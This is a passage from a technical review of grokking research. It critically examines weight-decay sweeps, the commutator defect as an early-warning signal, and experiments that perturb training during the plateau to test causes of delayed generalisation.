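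In other experiments, too, networks grokked without the norm falling. Truong and colleagues report that Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) produced grokking with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights, and that the norm often grew as the networks generalised. The norm also grew during generalisation in the addition networks of Kumar and colleagues.

These cases show that not every network must shrink to a critical norm before it can grok. They are compatible with the finding that a network can grok at any fixed norm, but if a higher norm only slows grokking, a rising norm can't bring the jump closer. Truong and colleagues restrict their claim to networks whose weight norm sets the scale of the output and to tasks whose solutions have a particular norm. Prakash and Martin's digit classifier should meet the first condition because it is a plain feedforward network. The remaining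 explanation is that digits can be classified by many solutions with different norms, but Truong and colleagues offer this kind of explanation only for parity, and only as a hypothesis.

The 1/λ law also fails at λ = 0, where it predicts an infinite delay but networks can still grok. If a network can generalise without weight decay, the delay should level off once weight decay becomes too weak to matter. None of the sweeps above shows this, but runs hit the step limit most often at the weakest settings. Some of the transformers that Wang and colleagues trained without weight decay took more than 500,000 steps to generalise, twice Xu's highest step limit.

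### The commutator defect

Xu's sweep is one of the few that measures a lead as well as a delay. The internal measure is the commutator defect, which compares two orders of training:

1. Draw two random batches of training examples, A and B.
2. From the current weights, take a gradient step on A and then one on B.
3. Start again from the same weights and take the steps in the opposite order.
4. Measure the distance between the two end points and divide it by the product of the lengths of the first steps.

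In symbols,

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the two end points, η is the step size, and g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches at the starting weights. If the gradients did not change from place to place, the order would not matter and D would be zero. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, also by Xu, repeats the measurement with five pairs of batches. It counts the defect as having risen when the median exceeds both ten times its early baseline and an absolute value of 20.

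Xu treats D as a measure of curvature, but it also depends on the size of the gradients. For small steps, the distance between the end points is about

η² · ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖

where H_A and H_B are the matrices of second derivatives on the two batches. If both gradients become ten times smaller and the curvature stays the same, this distance shrinks tenfold but the product in the denominator shrinks a hundredfold, so D grows tenfold. Gradients often shrink after a network has fitted its training data. The defect could therefore pass its threshold without any change in curvature, which may help explain why it also rises in some networks that never grok.

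### The lead at five strengths of weight decay

Xu measured the lead in the two-task networks at five strengths of weight decay, with three seeds each. Xu also trained new networks on three tasks, the third being a² + b² modulo 97, and measured the defect at three strengths of weight decay. The lead fractions are averages over individual results, so they can differ slightly from the ratio of the average steps.

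| Tasks | λ | Defect rises | Network groks | Lead | Lead fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 6,600 | 13,133 | 6,533 | 53% |
| Two | 0.5 | 15,400 | 16,200 | 800 | 5% |
| Two | 0.3 | 19,133 | 28,200 | 9,067 | 32% |
| Two | 0.2 | 17,667 | 45,067 | 27,400 | 61% |
| Two | 0.1 | 29,467 | 97,933 | 68,467 | 70% |
| Three | 1 | 1,833 | 12,089 | 8,900 | 82% |
| Three | 0.5 | 5,767 | 25,333 | 18,800 | 77% |
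| Three | 0.1 | 5,000 | 152,356 | 147,144 | 97% |

(The three-task averages don't quite add up. At λ = 1, the difference between the two steps is 10,256, not 8,900.)

Xu describes the lead fraction as V-shaped for two tasks but as rising steadily with weaker weight decay for three. In both cases, however, it dips at λ = 0.5. The three-task dip, from 82% to 77%, is small enough to be noise. The two-task dip is much deeper, and all three seeds had their smallest lead at λ = 0.5. But at λ = 1 the two-task lead fraction ranged from 25% to 69% between seeds, so the drop from λ = 1 to λ = 0.5 is poorly measured. Below λ = 0.5, the lead fraction rises in both cases as weight decay gets weaker.

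That rise resembles the earlier example in which features form at a fixed time and only the later shrinkage depends on weight decay. In the three-task networks, the defect rose at about the same step with λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, but the grokking step was six times as large with λ = 0.1. In the two-task networks, reducing λ from 0.5 to 0.2 nearly tripled the grokking step but made the defect rise only 15% later. Memorisation time can't explain the rise in the lead. If the two-task networks had all memorised at step 1,000, the lead would still be 5% of the time from memorisation to grokking at λ = 0.5 and 71% at λ = 0.1.

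The increase in lead from 5% to 70% may instead come largely from applying one timing rule to two differently shaped curves. With λ of 0.5 or more, the defect rose smoothly. With λ of 0.3 or less, it repeatedly spiked to between 100 and 5,000 times its baseline and fell back, while its running median stayed flat until just before the jump. Timing the lead from the first crossing therefore picks out an early spike, and longer runs give more chances for one. Requiring a sustained rise would have given a much shorter lead at weak weight decay. Repeating the analysis with that requirement would show how much of the trend remains.

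The order of events is better established than the size of the lead. The defect rose before the jump in all 15 two-task runs. For three tasks, Xu counts a positive lead in all 27 cases and calculates a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻⁹. However, the three tasks share one network and one defect curve, so only nine runs are independent, and the p-value is about 0.002. Memorisation presumably also comes before the jump in every run, so it would pass the same test.

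*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* also found longer lead fractions in slower runs, but it varied the learning rate and kept λ at 1. For translating commands into actions, its fitted formula is

lead = 0.149 · T_grok^1.18

The formula can't hold for long runs, because the lead it gives grows faster than the length of the run. For the network that grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the internal change before the start of training.

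### A spectral test of Tian's theory

Tian's theory predicts that features form more slowly when weight decay is weaker, and that similar features later push each other apart. *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, another of Xu's papers, tests both predictions on addition modulo 71, using Tian's two-layer network. The learning rate stays at 0.001 throughout. Tian and Xu both write weight decay as η, the usual symbol for the learning rate, but this report continues to use λ.

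To test the repulsion, Xu took the 200 most similar pairs of hidden units and checked how often the sign of their interaction matched the theory. With squared activations and λ = 0.0002, the median match over five seeds rose from 86.5% at epoch 50 to 95.5% at epoch 175 and 98.5% at epoch 300. Most of these networks had passed 99% test accuracy by about epoch 140, so the repulsion became most consistent after the jump. With ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, the match had already reached 99.5% at epoch 300 in the one seed tested, while the networks typically grokked around epoch 530. The choice of activation can therefore change whether the repulsion becomes consistent before or after the jump. These changes are small because the match was high from the start.

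With squared activations, a signal based on recent weight updates also came late. It fired a median of 35 epochs after test accuracy reached 99%, so it can confirm grokking but not predict it. With ReLU, it did not fire in any of the 15 networks that grokked.

The lead is calculated from another measure, which compares the hidden activations of every pair of training inputs. With random features, all pairs of different inputs are about equally similar. The measure is the relative size of the deviations from that pattern, and it counts as having moved when it passes 0.075. The table gives medians over five seeds, except at the weakest weight decay, which has only one run.

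| λ | Measure passes 0.075 | Test accuracy reaches 50% | Lead in epochs | Lead fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 23 | 102 | 79 | 77% |
| 0.0002 | 17 | 101 | 84 | 83% |
| 0.0001 | 20 | 174 | 154 | 89% |
| 0.00005 | 185 | 312 | 127 | 41% |
| 0.00001 | 527 | 1,094 | 567 | 52% |

Xu highlights the 567-epoch lead in the last row and gives epoch 1,527 as the grokking step. That lead is measured to the epoch when test accuracy reached 50%, but epoch 1,527 is when it reached 99%. Measured to 99%, the lead would be 1,000 epochs, or 65% of the 1,527 epochs.

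The paper concludes that the lead follows Tian's 1/λ prediction, but its calculation uses the grokking step, not the lead. Xu multiplied the roughly 200 epochs needed to grok at λ = 0.0001 by ten to predict about 2,000 at λ = 0.00001, and observed 1,527. This compares two settings, one of them with a single seed. The lead fits the prediction much worse. It was 154 epochs at λ = 0.0001, so it should have been 1,540 at λ = 0.00001, nearly three times the observed value. At λ = 0.00005 it should have doubled to 308, but it fell to 127.

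Halving weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.00005 also lowers the lead fraction from 89% to 41%, whereas the commutator defect's lead fraction rises as weight decay weakens. The choice of threshold may explain this drop. In networks without weight decay, the measure rose no higher than 0.0645, just below the threshold of 0.075. With very weak weight decay, the same early rise might also stop just below the threshold, and the measure would then cross it only during a later rise. If so, a threshold of 0.06 might give a nearly constant crossing time and a very different lead fraction.

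Crossing the threshold early is weak evidence that a network will grok. When Xu varied the modulus and the amount of training data, the measure crossed its threshold between about epochs 11 and 25 in all 60 runs, including those that did not grok within the training budget. With ReLU activations, the measure was already above the threshold before training began.

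## Experiments that change training during the plateau

An internal measure can lead the test-accuracy jump in every run without having any effect on it. Suppose weight decay shrinks two unrelated weights, A and B, by 0.1% per step. The measure depends only on A and crosses its threshold when A has halved, at about step 693. Test accuracy depends only on B and jumps when B has shrunk to a tenth of its size, at about step 2,303. The measure leads by about 1,610 steps with every seed, and its lead fraction is the same at any strength of weight decay. But setting A to zero by hand would not change when test accuracy jumps.

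To test whether an internal change affects the test-accuracy jump, an experimenter has to cause or prevent that change and see whether the timing of the jump changes. Weight decay sweeps can't isolate the effect of a single internal change because they alter the whole run.

### Short pulses of weight decay

In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang changed weight decay for only 500 epochs at a time:

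1. Train a baseline network and save its full state at regular intervals, including the optimiser's running averages.
2. Start a new branch from a state on the plateau, with weight decay slightly higher or lower than usual.
3. After 500 epochs, restore the usual weight decay and continue training, up to epoch 40,000 if necessary.
4. Record how much earlier or later the branch groks than the baseline.

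Weight-decay pulses started every 25 epochs, from the end of memorisation until 1,000 epochs before the baseline reached 95% test accuracy. Each starting point had ten branches, whose pulses changed weight decay by ±0.05 to ±0.25. Every step used the whole training set, so branches from the same state differed only in their pulse.

| Task | Usual weight decay | Baseline runs | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
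| Parity matching: are two numbers from 0 to 47 both even or both odd? | 5 | 30 | 81,190 |
| Sparse parity: do three particular bits out of 50 contain an odd number of 1s? | 1.5 | 24 | 89,750 |
| Addition modulo 67 | 2 | 16 | 68,320 |

That makes 70 baseline runs and 239,260 branches.

In the main example, a parity-matching run, weight-decay pulses early in the plateau shifted the grokking time, but with no consistent relation to the pulses' direction or strength. With pulses from around epochs 5,000–5,500 onward, more weight decay brought the jump forward, less delayed it, and stronger pulses had larger effects. This pattern appeared about 4,000 epochs before the baseline run reached 90% test accuracy, while its test accuracy was still at chance.

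To check the other parity-matching runs, Lin and Wang measured how closely the shifts from five pulse strengths followed a straight line. They rescaled the result so that 0 is the average for a random order and 1 is a perfect line. Averaged over the 30 runs, this score rose during the plateau and came close to 1 only near the end. The order therefore appears in more than one run, but the lead of 4,000 epochs comes from a single run. Sparse parity and addition showed the same change from disorder to order, on different timescales.

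The pulses are small, changing the weight decay by at most 5% in parity matching. Yet in some runs, many branches had still not reached 95% test accuracy by epoch 40,000, although every baseline had done so by epoch 10,000. If the jump came after a fixed total amount of decay, adding 0.25 for 500 epochs would only bring it forward by 0.25 × 500 / 5 = 25 epochs. A slight change in weight decay could therefore greatly alter the course of training.

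This sensitivity might also explain the early disorder. Even at the start of the plateau, extra weight decay could make the jump come a few dozen epochs earlier, as the slow drift described by Boursier and colleagues would suggest, while much larger erratic shifts hide the effect. If so, weight decay controls the pace throughout the plateau, and the change midway through is that the network becomes less sensitive. Averaging the shifts over many neighbouring starting points would help show whether weight decay has a small, consistent effect early on.

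Some networks are less sensitive. After their addition network had memorised the training data, Truong and colleagues shrank one layer's weights once, by 20%, and the grokking step stayed within about 3% of its usual value.

Lin and Wang also tried pulses of a different penalty, on the summed absolute values of the weights, in networks learning addition modulo 97. A stronger penalty again brought the jump forward and a weaker one delayed it. However, the shifts followed the order of penalty strength only close to the jump, so the long lead in parity matching may depend on the task or the type of regularisation.

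The timing of weight decay can matter even more on other tasks. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, trained transformers to apply two learned permutations in a row and tested them on unseen combinations. With the same total weight decay, networks that received it in the middle of training reached 85–91% accuracy, while those that received it early reached 10–15%, no better than chance.

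Ali found no such window on addition modulo 67. Networks grokked at about step 700 with constant weight decay and at about step 3,500 with weight decay during only part of training. This is a weak test of whether timing matters during the plateau. The restricted schedule began after 10% of training, so if the runs lasted 15,000–20,000 steps, as in Ali's other experiments, it began after the network with constant weight decay had grokked.

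### Do later pulses lead to a different solution?

A pulse can change when a network generalises, which solution it reaches, or both. To separate these effects, Lin and Wang compared each branch with its baseline at the moment when each first reached 95% test accuracy. They blended the two sets of weights, θ_A and θ_B, in varying proportions:

θ(s) = (1 − s)θ_A + sθ_B

As s goes from 0 to 1, the blend changes from the baseline into the branch. They measured the test loss at 51 values of s. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which this loss exceeds a straight line between the losses of the two networks. For example, if the networks have losses of 0.2 and 0.1, the line is at 0.15 halfway, so a halfway blend with a loss of 0.9 means the barrier is at least 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. A barrier near zero means a straight path of low loss connects the two solutions.

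The barriers shrank towards zero as the pulses came later, but higher doses still shifted the grokking time more. So late in the plateau, a pulse mainly changes when the network generalises and has little effect on which solution it reaches. Lin and Wang call this canalisation, a term from biology for development that becomes harder to divert.

In parity matching, the barriers fell rapidly around the time the shifts became ordered, but they were already low well before then. The choice of solution and the response to weight decay can therefore settle at different times, which is hard to reconcile with a single transition that changes everything at once.

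Barriers could also be low simply because a branch that splits off late shares more of its history with the baseline and has less time to move away from it. Lin and Wang checked this in three parity-matching runs by comparing pulses applied when the shifts became ordered with pulses applied 500 epochs earlier. They followed both sets of branches for several thousand epochs and plotted the directions in which the weights moved. The earlier pulses clearly changed those directions, while the branches from the later pulses largely overlapped with the baseline.

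A 500-epoch difference in the time available seems too small to explain this. However, the plots show only two dimensions of the movement, and there were only three runs.

A high barrier also doesn't prove that two networks have learned different rules. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves a network's predictions unchanged, but blending the swapped network with the original can give poor predictions. Some early pulses may have led to the same rule in a different arrangement of units.

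### What other measures showed on parity matching

Lin and Wang also looked for signs of progress in the unperturbed networks. The correct answers in parity matching form a checkerboard over the 48 × 48 table of inputs, so they adapted the restricted and excluded losses of Nanda and colleagues to keep or remove this checkerboard in the network's output. They tested these and two other measures in four runs:

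| Measure | When it changed |
|---|---|
| Restricted loss | began to fall about 50 epochs before the test loss |
| Excluded loss | fell during the plateau and rose again around the jump |
| Share of last-layer activity that follows the checkerboard | near zero until it rose with the jump |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | levelled off early |

They took readings every 25 epochs during the plateau, so the lead of the restricted loss is only about two readings.

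The change did not show in the weight norm either. In all 30 parity-matching runs, the average norm stayed within about 4% of its value at the end of memorisation, and it began a sustained fall only around when the test loss started to improve. This is evidence that a gradual loss of norm did not make the responses orderly. Changes in the norm and in how orderly the shifts were had a median correlation of −0.03, but this adds little evidence because it compares changes over short stretches of the plateau, where noise could hide a slower relationship.

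The networks' response to pulses therefore changed thousands of epochs before these measures indicated a general rule. But the useful structure may have formed where the measures could not detect it. A network can compare the parities of two numbers by first working out whether each is odd or even. The measure of last-layer activity counts only the combined pattern, so it would miss features for the separate numbers in earlier layers. Natural next steps would be to track those features and to measure class separation or rank.

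The response to a pulse is also no use as a live warning, because each starting point needs ten extra training runs and the experimenter learns whether the shifts are in order only after those runs have grokked.

### How the runs were chosen

Long plateaus with a clean jump were rare in parity matching. Of 1,000 baseline runs, 177 ended with at least 95% test accuracy. In 105 of those, at least 5,000 epochs passed between 99% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy, and test accuracy rose from 55% to 75% in fewer than 1,000 epochs. Lin and Wang analysed the first 30 of these 105 runs by seed number. For sparse parity, 24 of 508 runs passed a similar screening. They did not screen the 16 addition runs, which gave particularly consistent results.

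The screening used only the baseline accuracy curves, so it didn't directly favour runs with ordered shifts. But it excluded networks with short plateaus, in which a lead of 4,000 epochs would be impossible.

Selecting successful runs probably also affects the early-pulse results. Fewer than one in five parity-matching runs generalised within 10,000 epochs, so the selected runs were unusually successful. If an early pulse effectively puts a network on a new random training path, that path will often be worse than the selected one. A delay after such a pulse may therefore occur only because the baseline run was lucky.

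### Changing the optimiser when class separation rises

Golwala also changed training during the plateau, but used an internal measure to time the change. On multiplication modulo 97, the program changed the learning rate, the weight decay or both when the class-distance ratio crossed its usual threshold. The table gives the grokking step for each of the three seeds.

| Change | Seed 42 (flag at 5,100) | Seed 0 (flag at 4,300) | Seed 1 (flag at 4,600) |
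|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,400 | 4,800 | 5,500 |
| Learning rate × 5 | 5,200 | 4,400 | 5,100 |
| Weight decay × 3 | 5,600 | 4,500 | 4,900 |
| Both increases | 5,300 | 4,500 | 5,200 |
| Weight decay ÷ 10 | 15,900 | 14,400 | 18,500 |
| Learning rate ÷ 10 | not by 20,000 | 14,000 | not by 20,000 |

Every increase made the jump happen earlier, and every decrease delayed it or prevented it within the training budget. Golwala takes this as suggestive evidence that the ratio tracks a condition behind generalisation and isn't merely correlated with it.

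However, the same changes would probably affect the grokking time whatever triggered them. Sweeps show that networks usually grok sooner with more weight decay or a higher learning rate. To show that the flag matters, Golwala would need to make the same changes at other times, such as 1,000 steps before the flag, and find a different effect. Sivasankar's withdrawn causal claim had a related weakness.

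The size of the delays supports this ordinary explanation. Without any change, the networks took an average of 900 steps from the flag to the jump. If the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay, cutting weight decay to a tenth would extend it to 9,000 steps. The measured average was 11,600.

This calculation assumes that the cut lasted until the jump. According to Golwala's table, the program reversed each change after 500 steps, but a cut that short would remove only 450 steps' worth of ordinary decay. That seems too little to delay grokking by 9,500 to 13,000 steps, so either the cut lasted longer or the networks were extremely sensitive to it.

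The experiment shows that a rise in class separation isn't enough to produce an immediate jump. With weak weight decay, the networks needed at least another 10,000 steps after the ratio crossed its threshold. Some process that depends on weight decay still had to finish, which might equally have been the removal of the memorised table or further growth in class separation itself.

### Replacing attention heads

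Verma directly changed the weights of transformers trained on addition modulo 97. In these models, the attention heads first become similar around the time of grokking and later diverge. Verma measured this divergence by how much attention entropy varied between heads. When the variation peaked for a given seed, Verma reset two of the eight heads to new random weights or, in a matched run, reduced the overall weight norm. Verma ran each version with ten seeds at each of two strengths of weight decay and compared each run with an unaltered run that used the same seed.

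With a weight decay of 0.05, resetting the heads lowered the peak variation by an average of 0.055 (p = 0.0045). With a weight decay of 0.015, the drop was 0.021 and could be chance (p = 0.086). Reducing the norm had no significant effect at either weight decay. Verma concludes that the later divergence depends on the pattern of the heads, not the size of the weights.

The comparison with a norm change is useful, but the timing may have exaggerated the effect. Resetting two heads when variation would peak in an unaltered run could lower the recorded peak almost automatically, while reducing the norm would disturb the attention patterns much less. Resetting heads at several other times would show how much the timing matters.

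The experiment concerns what happens after grokking. All the networks that Verma analysed still grokked, and resetting the heads did not detectably change when they did. The result therefore doesn't show whether the early coordination between heads helps cause the jump.

### Changing the measured structure

Some experiments alter a network's internal structure more directly. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a small network until it had learned something general, then used its embedding to initialise a larger network. The larger network generalised without the usual delay, which is good evidence that a useful embedding can remove that delay. But the larger network had this embedding from the start of training, so the experiment doesn't show whether structure that forms during an ordinary plateau determines when the jump happens.

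A useful control for such experiments is a structure that is coherent but wrong for the task, because any orderly pattern might make training easier. A reader suggested this control for *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, according to the paper's acknowledgements.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* reports an experiment that tried to stop the entropy of a network's activations from falling during training. This entropy normally falls before the jump, as the activations concentrate in fewer directions. At every step, the experimenters replaced each example's last-layer activation with 90% of itself plus 10% of another example's, and computed the loss from this mixture. The average grokking step rose from 14,360 to 19,420, with ten seeds in each group.

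They then repeated the experiment while rescaling the weights to follow the norm of an ordinary run. Twenty-eight of 30 networks grokked, at step 22,664 on average. A change in the overall norm therefore can't explain the delay, and they conclude that the fall in entropy is its main cause.

But mixing also makes the training task harder, because the network has to give the right answer from an activation contaminated by another example. If the paired examples are unrelated, mixing multiplies the variance in every direction by about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so it doesn't raise the entropy directly, because the entropy depends only on how the variance is shared between directions. Any effect on the entropy must come from how the network adapts to the harder task, and this adaptation could delay grokking by itself.

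The experimenters acknowledge that mixing may have side effects on the gradients and the optimiser. They also know of no fully controlled causal test of any proposed mechanism for grokking. Similarly, Truong and colleagues controlled the weight norm but did not alter the Fourier features directly, so they describe the link between the two only as one of timing.

The missing experiment would change the measured structure while holding the norm and the training fit fixed. On modular addition, it could start three branches from a saved state on the plateau. One would strengthen the part of the embedding at the frequencies the baseline run ends up using, and another would weaken it. The third, a control, would make a change of the same size in random directions. In every branch, the experimenter would then adjust the remaining weights until the training predictions and each layer's norm matched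 those of the saved state.

If the Fourier structure helps cause the jump, strengthening it should move the jump earlier and weakening it should move the jump later, in both cases by more than the random change in the control branch does. If the jump moves no more than in the control branch, the structure is probably either a side effect or no longer what limits when the jump happens. Repeating the test at different points in the plateau, as Lin and Wang did with weight decay, could distinguish these two explanations.

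Adjusting the weights is the hard part of this experiment. Kim could change the slow component of a linear model without affecting any training prediction, but in a transformer the same weights can encode both the general rule and the memorised table. The optimiser's running averages would still reflect the weights from before the adjustment, so the control branch would be needed to measure how much of any shift comes from that mismatch.
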